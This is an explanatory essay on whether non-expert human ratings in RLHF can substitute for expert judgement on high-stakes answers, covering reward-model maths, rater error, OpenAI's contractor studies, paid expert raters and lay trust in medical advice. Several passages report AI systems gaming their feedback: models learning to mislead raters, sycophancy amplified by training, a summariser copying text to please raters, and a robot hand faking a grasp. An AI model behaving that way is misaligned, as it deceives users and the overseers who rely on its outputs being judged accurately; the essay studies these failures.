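# Can non-expert human feedback stand in for expert judgement when AI outputs are high-stakes?

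## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It comes late in training, after a first stage in which the model learns only to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After that stage alone, a model tends to ramble on from a question instead of answering it. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model with only the first stage of training names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. The model that has also gone through RLHF and related training gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

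The judgements come from raters, whom papers also call labelers or annotators. A rater reads two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the best one. For years most raters were contractors or ordinary users with no special knowledge of the subject. That hardly matters for a poem or a packing list, but it may matter a great deal for a prompt about a drug dose, suicidal thoughts, a filing deadline or a server vulnerability, because a rater who cannot see the error in an answer may well prefer that answer. It is an open question whether such ratings can replace expert judgement in these cases.

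An expert here is someone with the training that professionals in the subject need to judge the answer. Who counts as an expert depends on the question, so a cardiologist is a non-expert on tenancy law. A high-stakes output is an answer that can cause serious or irreversible harm if an error in it goes undetected. The definition specifies undetected errors because a wrong dose that a pharmacist will check is less dangerous than the same dose taken without a check.

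RLHF is now one part of a longer process. In Lambert's account, the model first imitates example answers, then goes through preference training, which includes RLHF and mostly shapes style. In a newer stage, a program checks answers that have a definite solution, as in mathematics. AI systems also supply some of the preference labels. Outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Much of this human data now comes from professional raters, who do the work as a job but are not necessarily doctors or lawyers. No program can check most open-ended medical or legal advice, so training on it still relies on human preferences, or a machine's imitation of them, as the standard.

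### From comparisons to a trained model

The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. One of their aims was to let non-expert users teach the program. Their contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The program learned most of the tasks from between half an hour and five hours of this work per task. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to define with a scoring rule.

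*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it with about 40 contractors to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The procedure has three steps.

In the first step, the current model writes several answers to a prompt and a rater picks one. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four answers at a time and asked only for the best, because they had found that people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores.

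Developers then train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward r. Training adjusts this network until the differences between its numbers match the raters' choices, according to a rule that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. If two answers have equal rewards, raters should prefer each one half the time. A difference of 1 corresponds to raters preferring the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, a difference of 2 to 88%, and a difference of 3 to 95%. The difference is the logarithm of the odds that a rater will prefer A. Chess ratings work in much the same way. In both, only differences matter, so adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change the predicted preferences.

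This arithmetic leaves out how much is at stake, because the gap reflects only how often raters prefer an answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Option A is always worth 1, and raters always see that. Option B is worth 10, but raters recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise put it at 0. Comparisons will favour A, 60 to 40, even though the raters' average value for B is 4. Comparisons can underweight a rare catastrophe in the same way, so a pleasant answer that is occasionally lethal can win most of them.

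A comparison also gives raters no natural way to say that both answers are bad. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer need not be correct; the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative. In the 2017 experiments, raters could mark two clips as impossible to compare, but the program then left that pair out of the data, so their response had no effect on the reward.

In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy at this point. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm moves probability towards the answers that score well. With no brake on this process, language models often end up producing nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

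training score = r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / starting probability of the answer)

The average of that logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β (beta) sets the price of moving. For this score the best possible policy has an exact form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r(answer) / β)

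A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and reduces the influence of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 when training a model to summarise news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. These values mean little without the scale of the rewards, since, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it.

### What is true, what raters say, what the reward model predicts

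Training raises the score that the reward model gives to the language model's answers. Whether the answers also get better depends on how closely true, rated and predicted quality agree, a distinction made in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). True quality is what the developers want, such as a program that works or advice that is sound. Measuring it typically takes experts, preferably several, with no time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. Rated quality is the judgement of individual people working under time pressure. Predicted quality is the reward model's output, an inexpensive imitation of the raters' judgements.

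Training on human ratings can go wrong in two ways. First, the reward model can mispredict what raters prefer. This error is often easy to spot because people reject the resulting text when they read it, and new comparisons can correct the reward model. Second, the raters themselves can misjudge what is true. In that case, new comparisons from the same kind of rater make the reward model reproduce their mistake more faithfully. The second error is the main concern for high-stakes answers.

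The standard statement of the problem is a 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues. They divide the problems with RLHF into "tractable" ones, which better practice could reduce within the method, and "fundamental" ones, which require something other than RLHF. Mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care are tractable. Many raters, they note, are paid per example, which rewards cutting corners. The fundamental problems include that people cannot evaluate difficult tasks well even with full information and plenty of time, and that clever outputs can mislead them. In their account, the reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them. They cite one experiment in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time, and another in which people overlooked security flaws that an AI coding assistant had introduced.

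The distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is still useful, even though the models in those studies are obsolete, because it separates a lack of time from a lack of knowledge. For example, an answer might recommend two medicines that are each safe alone but dangerous together. A pharmacist with thirty seconds may miss the problem but would catch it in ten minutes. Someone without the training can spend an afternoon on the answer and never realise that there was an interaction to look up. Better pay and a slower pace would fix the pharmacist's error but do little about the other. Wen and colleagues describe true quality in terms of experts without a time limit, which combines expertise with ample time, as do many comparisons between experts and crowds. If a study compares unhurried specialists with hurried lay people, its result cannot show whether the lay people did worse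 because they lacked time or because they lacked knowledge.

Raters can also be unable to see all of what they are judging. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was meant to learn to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to place itself between them and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) concludes from a similar case with a ball that feedback depends on what the evaluator believes has happened. A person rating medical advice usually sees the advice but not the patient's chart, let alone how the patient fared a month later. More expertise only partly makes up for this missing information.

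Agreement between raters does not solve these problems, although developers rely on it as a measure of quality. Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three early projects, covering agreement both among raters and between raters and researchers. Low agreement is a warning that something is wrong, but high agreement is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because raters who share a misconception will also agree.

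### The argument for ordinary raters

Non-expert raters are cheaper and far more numerous than clinicians or lawyers, but the stronger argument for using them is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes this an explicit assumption of its research programme, stating that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights than producing the right behaviour. It draws an analogy with computer science, where checking a solution can be much quicker than finding it. If this is right, people can train a system to do things that they could not do themselves. For example, nearly everybody can tell whether a robot has done a backflip, though few of us can do one.

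*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) still calls this idea the principle behind RLHF, and Lambert gives it as a core reason why preference data works so well.

The claim that an output is easier to judge than to produce is only comparative, and people easily mistake it for a claim that judging is easy. A person with no medical training would find it easier to judge a chemotherapy plan than to write one, but may be unable to do either to any useful standard. Rating the backflip takes no special knowledge, because everything that makes it good is visible to anyone who watches. A legal memo, by contrast, can be well written and still rest on a statute that the legislature repealed last year, which a rater without legal training may not notice.

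Leike and colleagues noted that judging an answer is no easier than producing one when there are very few possible answers, as with a yes-or-no question. If a model replies "yes" to "Can I take these together?", the rater has to work out the answer independently. They suggested asking the model for an explanation as well because, they argued, checking an explanation is usually easier than writing one. That works only if the rater can test the steps. Otherwise, a fluent explanation of a wrong answer gives the rater one more reason to accept it, and Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make models better at winning approval for wrong answers.

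Raters also have to check outputs carefully. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) warned that if they do not, a model may learn to give solutions that look good but are systematically flawed. It proposed that AI systems should point out possible flaws, since confirming a bug is easier than finding one. This is an early example of scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people judge outputs that they could not judge reliably unaided.

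So the argument holds when raters can see the signs of quality and have the time and motive to look for them, and when the model has not become good at faking them. All raters also make mistakes, and training can work despite them only if the mistakes differ from one rater to the next.

### Random error and shared error

Designers of these systems expected raters to make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Random errors like these mostly cancel out over many ratings, as they do in juries and polls.

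Many cheap, mediocre judgements can combine into a very good one. Suppose a question has a right and a wrong answer, and each rater independently picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote among three raters is right 65% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that the error is subtle enough to sound right to people without training, so each rater is right only 40% of the time. If the raters still work independently, a majority vote of three raters is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong because they all lean slightly towards the wrong answer.

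A developer could easily miss this by looking only at overall accuracy. On a test set where nine questions in ten are of the first kind and one in ten is of the second, a single rater would score 58% and the panel of 101 about 88%. But accuracy on the subtle questions would fall from 40% with a single rater to 2% with the panel, and those questions would account for roughly five in six of the panel's mistakes. If the subtle errors are also the dangerous ones, the panel would do worse than a single rater on the questions that matter most.

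Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw the same distinction for training data. They suspect that raters who spend long hours with distressing material start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in that state, and the state shifts their preferences by δ, the average preference moves by f × δ however many labels the developer buys. If a fifth of the labels are affected and the shift is 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points.

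Raters who share an employer, a region and a set of instructions may also make correlated judgements, which reduces the independent evidence behind the average without changing the average itself. In one of the paper's illustrations, which uses made-up inputs, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and it is still a hypothesis that strain shifts preferences in real systems. But the calculation is the same whatever causes the correlation, and a common misconception about medicine seems at least as likely as fatigue to cause shared errors.

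Researchers use majority votes mainly for evaluation. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, took the majority of three labelers when they compared finished models. A reward model instead fits the proportion of raters who prefer each answer, so if 60% prefer a wrong answer, the model scores it about 0.4 higher than the alternative. More raters of the same kind make the estimate of that gap more precise.

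### What optimisation does with the error

A gap of that size may matter more than it sounds, because the formula for the optimal policy divides the reward by β before taking the exponential.

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a medical question. At first it gives the correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong but more fluent one 10% of the time. Raters prefer the fluent answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(1 / 0.25), or about 55. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 6:1, so the model now gives the wrong answer about 86% of the time.

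If 73% of raters instead favour the correct answer, the same multiplication works in reverse and the wrong answer's share falls to about 0.2%. The table gives the wrong answer's final share for several levels of rater preference and several values of β, with a starting share of 10% in every case.

| Raters who prefer the wrong answer | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 23% | 86% | over 99.9% |
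| 60% | 14% | 36% | 86% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 27% | 4% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

The second row is the subtle error from the voting example, where each rater is right 40% of the time. The bottom row shows why RLHF became popular. With strong optimisation, raters who are right only somewhat more than half the time can nearly eliminate an error that the model used to make one time in ten. The outcome depends on whether raters are right more or less than half the time, which can differ between kinds of error within a single batch of training data.

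Real training is more complicated than this. A model chooses among far more than two answers, and the algorithm only approximates the optimal policy. A reward model also generalises across prompts, so good judgements on one question may offset bad ones on another, or bad judgements may undermine good ones. The β in the table also assumes that rewards are on the scale set by the preference formula.

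The change in a behaviour also scales with how undecided the model was about it before training, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training therefore can't amplify a wrong answer that the model never gives, but it can amplify one that the model gives only rarely. With a reward gap of 1 and β at 0.25, a wrong answer that starts at one in a thousand ends at about 5%.

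The same paper supports its algebraic account of this mechanism with experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes. The researchers took factual questions in which the user states or hints at a mistaken view, generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that went along with the mistake had the higher average reward. The researchers then had a model write many answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a simple substitute for training. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

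That is good support for the direction of the effect, but weaker evidence of its size in medicine or law. Shapira and colleagues mention these as fields where agreeing with a false belief can be unsafe, but their experiments used general-knowledge questions and did not cover either field. They offer two explanations for why raters would reward agreement with an error. A rater may know that the user is wrong and still prefer the kinder reply, or may share the user's mistaken belief and so think the answer that agrees with it is correct.

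## OpenAI's contractors and the researchers who checked them, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI researchers ran three experiments in which contractors rated text from language models. The researchers rated some of the text themselves to measure how closely the contractors' judgements matched their own. The tasks were mostly summaries and everyday writing, with little at stake, but the researchers were unusually open about what the contractors missed.

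### Summaries that copied

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues recruited raters through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In two of the four tasks, raters read a passage of fiction and chose among four continuations, picking the happiest in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After only 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Quadrupling the data brought no clear improvement.

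The other two tasks were summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and summarizing posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with their own summary, headed TL;DR ("too long; didn't read").

To check the ratings, two researchers answered 100 questions that five contractors had already answered. Each question asked for the best of four texts, so random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. The paper's main text says researchers and contractors agreed 38% of the time on happy continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries. A table in its appendix instead gives those figures for pairs of contractors, and lists agreement between researchers and contractors as 44% on continuations and 38% on summaries. In both versions, the researchers agreed with the contractors much less often than with each other.

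The trained summarisers were "smart copiers", in the paper's words. After training on 60,000 ratings, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the text, a method that needs no training, to the human summaries even more often, 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. They also narrowly preferred those three sentences to the trained model's summaries.

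The instructions help to explain this. They required accurate summaries and had raters mark down anything that did not appear in the text, but they did not discourage copying. Checking a copied sentence only requires finding it in the article, whereas checking a paraphrase requires reading the whole article and testing each claim against it. A rater who mainly looked for copied sentences could therefore work quickly and still follow the instructions. The original model sometimes copied, and its copied summaries tended to be accurate, so raters chose them over others. The reward model learned to favour copied text, and training then made copying the norm.

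The copying that raters rewarded had real value because it kept summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, and the copying model got 26 right on Reddit and 29 on news, while the original model got 6 right on each. A model trained on human-written summaries paraphrased more but often swapped names or joined sentences into false ones, and it got only 8 right on Reddit and 19 on news. But the researchers wanted summaries that condensed the text, and copying was a poor substitute for that. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters had evaluated a different kind of quality from the one the researchers had in mind.

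Quality control did not catch the problem. Scale tested its freelancers on benchmark questions, counting an answer as correct if several trusted contractors had agreed on it. These tests would expose a careless worker, but a freelancer who took the same shortcut as the trusted contractors would presumably pass. Ratings also fed into training almost immediately, so by the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

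The paper calls it "perilous" to have the same raters both train and evaluate a model. A high score then shows only that the model has learned to please those raters. They will overlook the same flaws in the final test that they overlooked during training, and training rewards the model for exploiting those flaws. The model's 96% win rate over human writers therefore should not be taken at face value. The researchers published samples of its output so that readers could judge for themselves.

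One failure in the same project took no expertise to spot. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and overnight the model learned to write sexually explicit text, which the instructions told raters to mark lowest, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The paper suggests letting any rater halt a training run, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can stop production by pulling a cord.

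### Closer supervision

A year later, an overlapping group at OpenAI tried again with better data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) concentrated on Reddit posts and supervised their raters much more closely. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, argued over their disagreements, and then wrote the instructions. During paid training, new contractors were shown which summary the researchers had chosen for some comparisons, and why. Only contractors who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

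The work was also slower. Raters earned an hourly wage. Before seeing the original post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's tasks came from a shared pool so that the researchers could track agreement. The researchers also answered raters' questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and fired the weakest performers.

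Raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). These percentages can't be compared directly with the 2019 ones, because each choice was now between two summaries, so guessing alone would produce 50% agreement. A rough correction is to take how far each rate is above chance and divide it by the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

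| Reddit summaries | Agreement by chance | Two researchers | Researcher and contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | 25% | 61% | 38% or 46% |
| 2020, better of two | 50% | 73% | 77% |
| 2019, share of the distance covered | | 48% | 17% or 28% |
| 2020, share of the distance covered | | 46% | 54% |

The correction is crude, and the two projects compared summaries from different models. Still, the researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, while the contractors agreed with the researchers much more than before. The contractors' small lead over the researchers in 2020 is within the margin of error. So a good part of the 2019 gap came from how the contractors were working, and supervision could close that part.

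The new raters' judgements also help separate mistakes from reasonable preferences in the earlier results. On news articles, they too preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries. The researchers checked this by hand and mostly agreed with the raters. The human-written summaries, originally written as bullet points, were often worse than the top of the article. On Reddit posts, however, simple copying did badly with the new raters. The 89% in the 2019 news results may therefore be due as much to the reference summaries as to the raters, while the 97% on Reddit looks more like the result of poor rating.

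Most of the remaining disagreement behaved like random error, which averages out. Taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Removing the labels of the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, so even those labels contained some information. When researchers discussed a comparison with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, perhaps because one had noticed something the other had missed.

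All this worked because the researchers were entitled to decide what counted as a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues define the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", so teaching raters to imitate those judgements was the same as teaching them to be right. A machine-learning researcher has no such authority over the correct dose of a blood thinner, and a contractor who learned to agree with that researcher about doses might learn the researcher's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues recognise a version of this limit, writing that researchers' labels are probably not the right gold standard for more complex tasks, where people may disagree about what a model should do.

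The material was also easy to judge. The researchers kept only forums that the general public could understand, and about two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. Roughly 2,000 posts came from a legal advice forum and almost 300 from one where people asked doctors questions. But a rater could judge a summary of a tenant's dispute without knowing any housing law, because they only had to check it against the post on the screen. Stiennon and colleagues described a summariser's errors as "fairly low-risk and easy to spot" and expected later systems to make subtler and more dangerous ones.

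### InstructGPT and the meaning of agreement

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues kept the close supervision but broadened the tasks to almost any request a customer might type. Nearly half of the prompts asked the model to generate text. The paper's examples include requests for a story about a bear befriending a seal at the beach and for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

The researchers used a screening test to select about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged offensive or upsetting text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts and named the cultural groups and topics for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for about 75% agreement. None of the tasks tested knowledge of medicine, law or any other profession.

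OpenAI knew that some prompts required expertise its raters lacked. A footnote says that raters were generally told to skip these. This keeps uninformed ratings out of the data, but the finished model still answers such questions, based on what raters rewarded elsewhere. For the final tests, OpenAI also told raters not to favor a much more helpful answer over a slightly more truthful one in "high stakes" domains, such as therapy and medical or legal advice. Raters can follow that rule only if they know which answer is more truthful. When rating the training data, contractors had also put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness.

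Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples to imitate. InstructGPT also improved in ways that ordinary raters could verify. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a text in the prompt, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The model had also picked up some of its raters' habits. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied at length that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspect it did this partly because they had told raters to reward modesty about uncertain claims.

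Ouyang and colleagues made a real advance by testing InstructGPT with people who had not helped train it. These raters came from the same suppliers as the original ones but had taken no screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. InstructGPT had clearly learned more than the quirks of 40 individuals, but the new raters could still miss errors that the original raters also lacked the knowledge to catch.

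The original raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the held-out raters 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high given the complexity of the task, and they are about as high as the researchers' agreement in 2020. They are still compatible with almost any level of accuracy. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, and that two raters judge independently, each with probability p of being right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

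P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the agreement rate unchanged, so a rate of 72.6% fits raters who are right 84% of the time and raters who are right 16% of the time equally well.

A realistic worry is that OpenAI's contractors were right about most questions but usually wrong about the few that needed training they didn't have. If raters are right 85% of the time on nine questions in ten and 20% of the time on the tenth, they will agree with each other about 74% of the time overall. They will agree 68% of the time on the difficult questions alone, which would alarm few people looking at the data. The only way to find those questions is to compare the ratings with an outside standard, such as a test result, a known outcome or a qualified person's judgement, though experts can also disagree among themselves. Most of the comparisons in InstructGPT's training data went to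 only one contractor each, to save money, so there was usually no second opinion to compare.

### Hiring doctors and lawyers

Since then, developers have started to pay for expertise. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that the work has moved from rote labelling to professional gigs paying $100 an hour or more, in which people review AI-generated work, show how they approach a problem or evaluate a model's responses. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised hourly rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

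The best-known recruiter is Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers, doctors and financial consultants, often for work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A Financial Times profile by Bethan Staton, summarised in the newsletter Ben's Bites, gives the same headcount and reports total pay of about $2 million a day, with an average of $95 an hour and up to $375 for radiologists. These figures imply about 42 minutes of paid work per person per day, so for most of these people it is a sideline.

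More recent figures are larger and harder to interpret. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has more than five million experts in its network and has raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. Mercor also advertises payments of $4 million a day. That would be 80 cents each for five million people, so only a small part of the network can be doing paid work on any given day.

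At these prices, cost is a weaker reason to leave professionals out than it used to be. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of rating for their whole project. Even at the radiologists' top rate, 5,000 hours would cost less than $2 million, which a leading AI company can afford for a subject as sensitive as medicine.

The professionals also do more than choose between two answers. The Information reports that one company paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist science questions, which took about two hours each, and that OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar questions from customers. Some of Mercor's contractors write the scoring guides that developers use to train and test their models.

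Platforms still use general raters, however. Experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS, so the other 70% are not experts. The word "expert" is also used loosely. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, found that typical advertised pay for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. The two platforms were probably not buying the same level of skill. Mercor's contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements, so a patient who asks a chatbot about heart medication cannot find out whether a cardiologist ever marked a similar answer.

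## Lay people judging medical answers

Medical advice, unlike a summary, usually comes with no source text to check it against, so a lay reader must decide from its wording whether to believe it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025) tested how well ordinary people do this.

The researchers took 150 questions patients had posted on HealthTap, an online health service, and the doctors' replies. The language model GPT-3 answered the same questions, and four physicians graded its answers for accuracy. By their grades, 56% of the answers were high-accuracy and 44% were low-accuracy. The researchers chose 30 doctors' replies, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, in which every participant read ten questions, each with one answer.

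In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. Their guesses were about as accurate as chance: they were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

In the second experiment, which is more directly relevant to ratings, participants judged the quality of answers without knowing who had written them. The figures are averages on a scale from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

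| | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' replies. They found even the low-accuracy AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' replies, and their ratings of the two did not differ significantly on the other measures.

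### How much the participants missed

The study's headline comparison with doctors is weak evidence that people cannot recognise bad advice. The doctors' replies were short forum posts, averaging about 47 words. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors tend to write such posts voluntarily, and probably aim to be useful rather than to give the best answer they can. Some of the replies contain typing errors, and one repeats the patient's whole question before answering it. The researchers did not select the replies for accuracy, so a participant who preferred an AI answer to a doctor's was not necessarily making a mistake.

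Comparing the two groups of AI answers is a better test. Participants accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. If every low-accuracy answer counts as wrong, 87% is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. The eight-point difference was not statistically significant, but with 30 answers in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell them apart.

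Even if that ability is real, it is of little use. In the original set of 150 answers, 56% were in the high-accuracy group. If lay readers filtered that set at the rates in the table, 58% of the answers they approved would be high-accuracy. About two thirds of the answers they rejected would be low-accuracy, but they would reject fewer than one answer in ten.

One exchange from the study helps explain why. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". Its mistake was to leave out the collapsed lung and the drainage tube. A reader who doesn't know where the air comes from has no reason to notice the omission, so the reply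 sounds sensible and modest.

The accuracy grades are also less reliable than they seem. A physician could mark an answer "yes" (all of it is accurate), "no" (it includes inaccurate information) or "maybe" (the information is debatable or depends heavily on the situation). An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" went into the low-accuracy group even though no physician had found a false statement in it. Shekar and colleagues also give two conflicting descriptions of the cut-off. Under one description, an answer with any "no" can't be in the high-accuracy group, but under the scoring rule, an answer with three "yes" marks and one "no" would qualify.

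The physicians knew that an AI had written the answers they were grading, which may have made them harsher. Three of them also graded the doctors' replies and rated the AI answers clearly less accurate. Six other physicians graded the same material without knowing who had written what and found no significant difference in accuracy. Some answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group partly because the graders knew an AI had written them. If so, the participants who accepted those answers were less gullible than the false positive rate suggests.

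Participants were imagining themselves as patients, and they said they would be about as likely to look for more information after a low-accuracy answer (3.88) as after a doctor's reply (3.94). GPT-3 is also long obsolete, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But they write at least as smoothly, so there is little reason to expect their remaining mistakes to be easier for a lay reader to spot.

### Confident wording

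It is unclear what participants were responding to, if not accuracy. Shekar and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in the answers' length, emotional tone or reading difficulty, but these are crude measures. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) deliberately changed the style of answers.

The researchers had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to tell the models to be either cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked the answers for several kinds of error, including factual ones, and the researchers marked a sample themselves as a stand-in for experts. The table leaves out answers where the model refused to help.

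| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed many errors in every row, but they also ranked the rows wrongly, which is a more serious problem. By the researchers' count, the assertive answers contained the most errors and the cautious ones the fewest, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers' marks reversed this order. A reward model trained on those marks would treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, although in this set of answers it went with more errors.

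More crowd opinions would not have fixed this. About four people marked each answer, and the researchers generally took the majority view, so one person who found an error could be outvoted by three who had not looked as hard. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind, though Hosking and colleagues still describe their agreement as good. As with InstructGPT's raters, that agreement did not show that their judgements were accurate.

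Raters' judgement of one quality also affects their judgement of others. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters seem to find more wrong with an answer once they have decided it is bad, and presumably less if they like it.

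A separate group gave each answer a single score for overall quality, and more assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). Confident wording may have raised the scores, or good answers may simply sound more assured. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but the models also differed in many other ways that could explain the result.

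The experiment is three years old, and its "experts" were the researchers, who knew what they were testing. But its main result is about how readers respond to a confident tone, and better models do not change that response.

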